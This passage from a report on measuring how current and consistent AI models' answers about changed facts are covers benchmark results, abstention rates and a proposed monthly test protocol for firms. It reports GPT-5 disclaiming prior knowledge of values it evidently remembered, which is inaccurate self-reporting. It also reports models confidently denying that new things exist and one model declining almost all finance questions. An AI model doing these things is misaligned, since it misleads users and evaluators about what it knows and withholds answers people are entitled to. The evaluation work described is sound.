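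| DeclineCraft | On demand | Compares dated copies of a wiki; researchers review the questions about new items | Covers additions, not changed values |
| ViAdminShift | New versions planned | Compares two independent versions of the official mapping and settles conflicts from the legal texts | One reform in one country |

LiveNewsBench leaves out questions whose answers might change, which is the most reliable way to keep an answer key correct. But a currency test needs those questions. Like the Stanford audit of news chatbots, LiveNewsBench measures whether an assistant can find new facts, not whether it still repeats outdated ones.

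Answers taken from official sources need checking too. Vietnam changed the legal status of some provinces and communes during 2026, so the answers to four ViAdminShift questions are now correct only for July 2025. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, examined errors in the answer keys of three existing sets of questions about changing facts. In 76% of these errors, the answer had changed since the key was written, and in another 10%, the cited page no longer supported the answer.

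### What the newest tests found

FinCutBench and ViAdminShift both appeared in November 2026 and include current-generation models. Li and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall around October 2025 and reached its lower level in June 2026. To check that the later questions were not simply harder, they gave the same ones to four much older Qwen models, whose accuracy stayed generally close to the 25% expected from guessing. This control would be easy to add to any monthly test.

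The ViAdminShift results are more surprising because many models had learned about the reform but did not apply it. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models and counted 20 as having learned about the reform because they gave the new province for at least half of the test wards when the question mentioned the reorganisation. When the question just gave an old address and asked for its province, 14 of those 20 answered with only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised that figure to 100% for six models.

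A chat app usually puts the date in the system prompt, where it had much less effect than in the question. With today's date in the system prompt and reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. GPT-6 did so in at least 70% of answers even with reasoning on. With the date in the question and reasoning on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

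Part of this may come from the questions, since an address in an abolished district can reasonably suggest that the user wants the old province. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 did much better when the question used a ward's new name. DeepSeek's model and Haiku 5.5 still often gave the old province, so the wording doesn't fully explain their answers. A test with only one wording would have been misleading, because the plain question makes most of these models look ignorant of the reform, while the question that mentions it makes them look up to date.

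Mentioning a change can also prompt a model to guess. MiniMax-M3, which had no knowledge of the reform, went from 0% to 43% correct when the question mentioned the reorganisation, probably by naming a plausible neighbouring province. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 became 18 to 21 percentage points less accurate on wards whose province had stayed the same, because they assigned those wards to a different province too. If the test had left out the unchanged wards, a tester could have mistaken a tendency to assume change for knowledge of the reform.

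### Abstention and denial

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that measures how often models guess when they lack an answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If both reports used the same version of the test, the newest model guesses somewhat more than the one before it.

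The rate does not show how often a user will get a wrong answer, which also depends on accuracy. If a model is right on a share *a* of questions and has a hallucination rate *h*, the share of wrong answers is

$$(1-a)\,h$$

A model that answers 80% of questions correctly, gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest and declines the others is wrong on 12% of all questions. A model that answers 40% correctly and gives wrong answers to 20% of the rest is also wrong on 12%, but it declines almost half of all questions.

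AA-Omniscience concerns missing knowledge in general. A model may detect that it never learned a fact, but if it learned the old deadline, it has an answer and no sign that the answer is wrong. A low rate on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model will warn users about changed facts. The test also doesn't measure consistency, since it runs each of its 3,000 questions only once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

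How often a model abstains depends heavily on the questions and the instructions. When Li and colleagues allowed models to decline multiple-choice questions about finance, GPT-6 Astra declined 96.4% of the time. Users would find a model that declines this often almost as unhelpful as one that always guesses, so a currency test also has to count how often a model abstains on facts that haven't changed.

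DeclineCraft does this with 700 questions that its document collection can answer and 300 about things added to Minecraft after 31 March 2025, the date of the newest documents. One of the 300 is about copper horse armour. Qwen3 32B replied that this was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give no protection. Thakur and colleagues class this reply as a denial, because an item missing from old documents may well exist by now.

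Letting a model reason longer made denials more common. Without documents to consult, eight of the 13 models whose reasoning could be switched on and off admitted ignorance significantly less often with it on, by 14 points on average, and none did so more often. Most of the lost admissions became denials. Giving models related documents raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of 40 combinations of model and setting, perhaps because the documents made the gap visible. But when the models could request up to two more rounds of documents, the rate fell again in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. Larger models were more accurate but no better at abstaining. The results may not apply to tax or medicine, where a careless denial can do more harm and developers may have trained models to be more careful.

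### Answers as of a past date

Professionals often need the answer as of a past date, such as the law in force when a client signed a contract. The dated test item covers this case with no extra research, because the correct answer to "What was the deadline on 10 June 2026?" is the old value.

In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability, ignoring everything that happened after a given date. They told models from 2024 to assume a date one week, one month or one year before an unexpected event, then asked for the exact date of the event. The right response was to decline. They counted only events that the model could date correctly when asked normally, because a model cannot leak a date it does not know. The table shows how often models gave the real date, first with the assumed date alone and then with an added instruction not to use later information.

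| Model | One week before | One month before | One year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% → 38% | 34% → 10% | 12% → 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% → 27% | 35% → 5% | 28% → 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% → 98% | 97% → 94% | 86% → 72% |

This failure was partly due to how the questions were worded. One question was when the cruise ship Costa Concordia "ran aground", and the past tense makes little sense on a date before the accident. But leaks also occurred in tasks without that flaw. When models had to list notable research papers published before a certain date, at least 38% of the lists contained a leak with every prompt tested.

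Avoiding leaks can also make the answer much worse. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict share prices, the added instruction cut leaks from 87% to 7%, but the average gap between the model's predictions and those of human analysts grew from about $72 to $491.

A model may also follow such an instruction only superficially. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 choose values for past economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and say whether it already knew each one. Telling it to answer as of an earlier date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. Someone who tests an investment strategy on past data this way could mistake outcomes the model remembers for successful predictions.

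A lawyer has a different problem, because the assistant may know the current statute but must apply the old one. Phan and Nguyen's results are more relevant here. When a question asked for a ward's province as of January 2025, nine of 11 models gave only the old province, which was correct at that date, in at least 88% of answers. GPT-6 Luna and Tencent's HY4 did so in only about 45%. A model can thus wrongly favour either the old or the new version, and the only way to tell whether it is following the date or just favouring one version is to ask about dates both before and after the change.

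### A joint protocol

None of these tests measures all three of how out of date an assistant's answers are, how much they vary between runs, and how much of each is due to search. Phan and Nguyen's repeated runs suggest that currency and consistency need to be measured together. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only the new province for about half of the old addresses. When the researchers ran 80 of these questions three times, only 56% got the same kind of answer every time. Models that nearly always gave the old province were much more consistent. An assistant that has partly learned a change can therefore be less consistent than one that has not learned it at all.

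A firm could start with 100 facts from its own field, 60 that have changed and 40 that have not. A third of the changes would be less than three months old, a third between three months and a year, and a third older. Keeping these proportions fixed makes scores comparable from month to month. The changes should also come from many separate laws or notices. If one finance act altered 30 thresholds, an assistant that had learned about the act might get all 30 right, but those answers would be little more evidence of currency than one correct answer.

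Each fact needs three wordings of its question that mean the same on the day of the test, one of which states the date. The tester runs each wording five times under each of three search settings, always in a new chat with memory off. Answers with search off show what the model learned in training, and answers with search forced show what the assistant can find. When the assistant chooses whether to search, the answers show what staff will get, and the tester records which runs used search. For 100 facts, that makes 100 × 3 × 5 × 3, or 4,500 replies. Each changed fact also gets two extra questions, one that asks for the answer as of a date before the change and one that mentions the new value. Running each of these five times, with the assistant choosing whether to search, adds 600 replies.

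A test of currency has to use the product's own search, because changing the search tool can change the score. In LiveNewsBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of questions correctly with the researchers' search software and 40% with Anthropic's search service. GPT-5.2 answered 74% correctly with the researchers' software and 90% with OpenAI's search service.

The whole test then has to be repeated every month, because providers replace models and can rewrite the hidden instructions that control when they search. One set that Amani and colleagues extracted from GPT-4.1 mini directs it to search whenever outdated information would be damaging, and a small edit to that instruction could change the results for every tax question. Old scores also quickly become less useful. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) used monthly results from a coding test to predict the next month's scores.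 Results from one month earlier were off by 8 percentage points on average, and results from a year earlier by 19.

### Reading the results

The table shows invented results for four of the questions in one wording, as the number of correct answers in ten runs. (Ten runs make the pattern easier to see than five.)

| Question | Search off | Search forced | Assistant's choice | Runs that searched by choice |
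|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing deadline, changed in July | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Late-filing penalty, changed in August | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Whether a driver is an employee, unchanged | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Standard tax rate, unchanged | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

In the fourth column, the assistant is right six times in ten on both the deadline and the driver. If the four wrong answers on each match each other, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs agree. Testing accuracy and consistency in ordinary use therefore could not distinguish the deadline from the driver.

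The other columns can distinguish the two causes. For the deadline, the model knows only the old date, so it was wrong in the four runs without a search and right in every run with one. If searching made no difference, the chance of the four wrong answers falling on exactly those four runs would be 1 in 210. Staff can fix this by forcing a search. For the driver, the score is the same in every setting and there is no old value to repeat, so random variation is the most likely cause and a person should decide the question.

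Search rarely corrects the assistant's old knowledge of the penalty. The assistant searched on every run and still gave the old figure eight times, perhaps because most pages about the penalty are older than August. Hu and colleagues' method can show why. They rerun a failed question with only the right page, then add the other pages. If the model fails only after they are added, the other pages caused the error. This was the main reason for failure in their tests, while most failures in Kale's tests came from poor queries and sources. Hu and colleagues' questions were harder, and many came from a set that experts had refined until leading models failed.

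They also point out that in earlier tests a model could usually succeed by choosing the newest page. A firm should therefore include some questions where the newest page is the wrong choice, for example because it describes a bill that has not passed or another country's deadline.

The same comparisons work for the whole set, using averages. Suppose answers about changed facts are current 12% of the time with search off, 58% when the assistant chooses whether to search, and 81% with search forced. Skipped searches then lower the score by about 23 points. If unchanged facts score 94% with search forced, about 6 of the remaining 19 points are ordinary errors, and the other 13 come from outdated pages or from the model relying on what it learned in training over what the search returned. For facts where any mistake would be serious, the firm can add pass^5, the chance that all five runs are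 right.

### Costs and blind spots

If a question costs £20 to prepare and a run costs 20p, as in the earlier example, the 100 facts cost £2,000 to set up and the 5,100 monthly replies cost £1,020. Someone also has to check every month that all 100 answers are still right, at perhaps £5 each. Replacing about seven facts a month as the newest ones age costs another £140. The monthly total is around £1,660. A small firm would do better to share the work with others in its field.

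That price doesn't cover testing the chat app by hand, which would take 85 hours at a minute per reply. A practical compromise is to run the full set through the developer interface and ask about 20 facts five times each in the app, which takes less than two hours.

A test with 60 changed facts can detect only large differences. If an assistant is current on 80% of them and always gives the same answer to the same question, the standard error of its score is about 5 percentage points. Phan and Nguyen estimated that their sets of 80 wards could detect only differences of roughly 20 percentage points or more, because many wards belonged to the same few provinces.

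The test would also miss any change that the firm's staff had missed, because the key would still hold the old value. One safeguard is to check the official source whenever several runs agree on an answer that differs from the key.

Publishing the questions would spoil them, because assistants could find the answers through search and later models could learn them in training. To learn how often staff ask about changed facts, the firm would need a sample of their real questions, with confidential details removed. Short questions also can't show whether an assistant will use an old threshold deep in a long client letter, so someone still has to check a few finished letters against the answer key.
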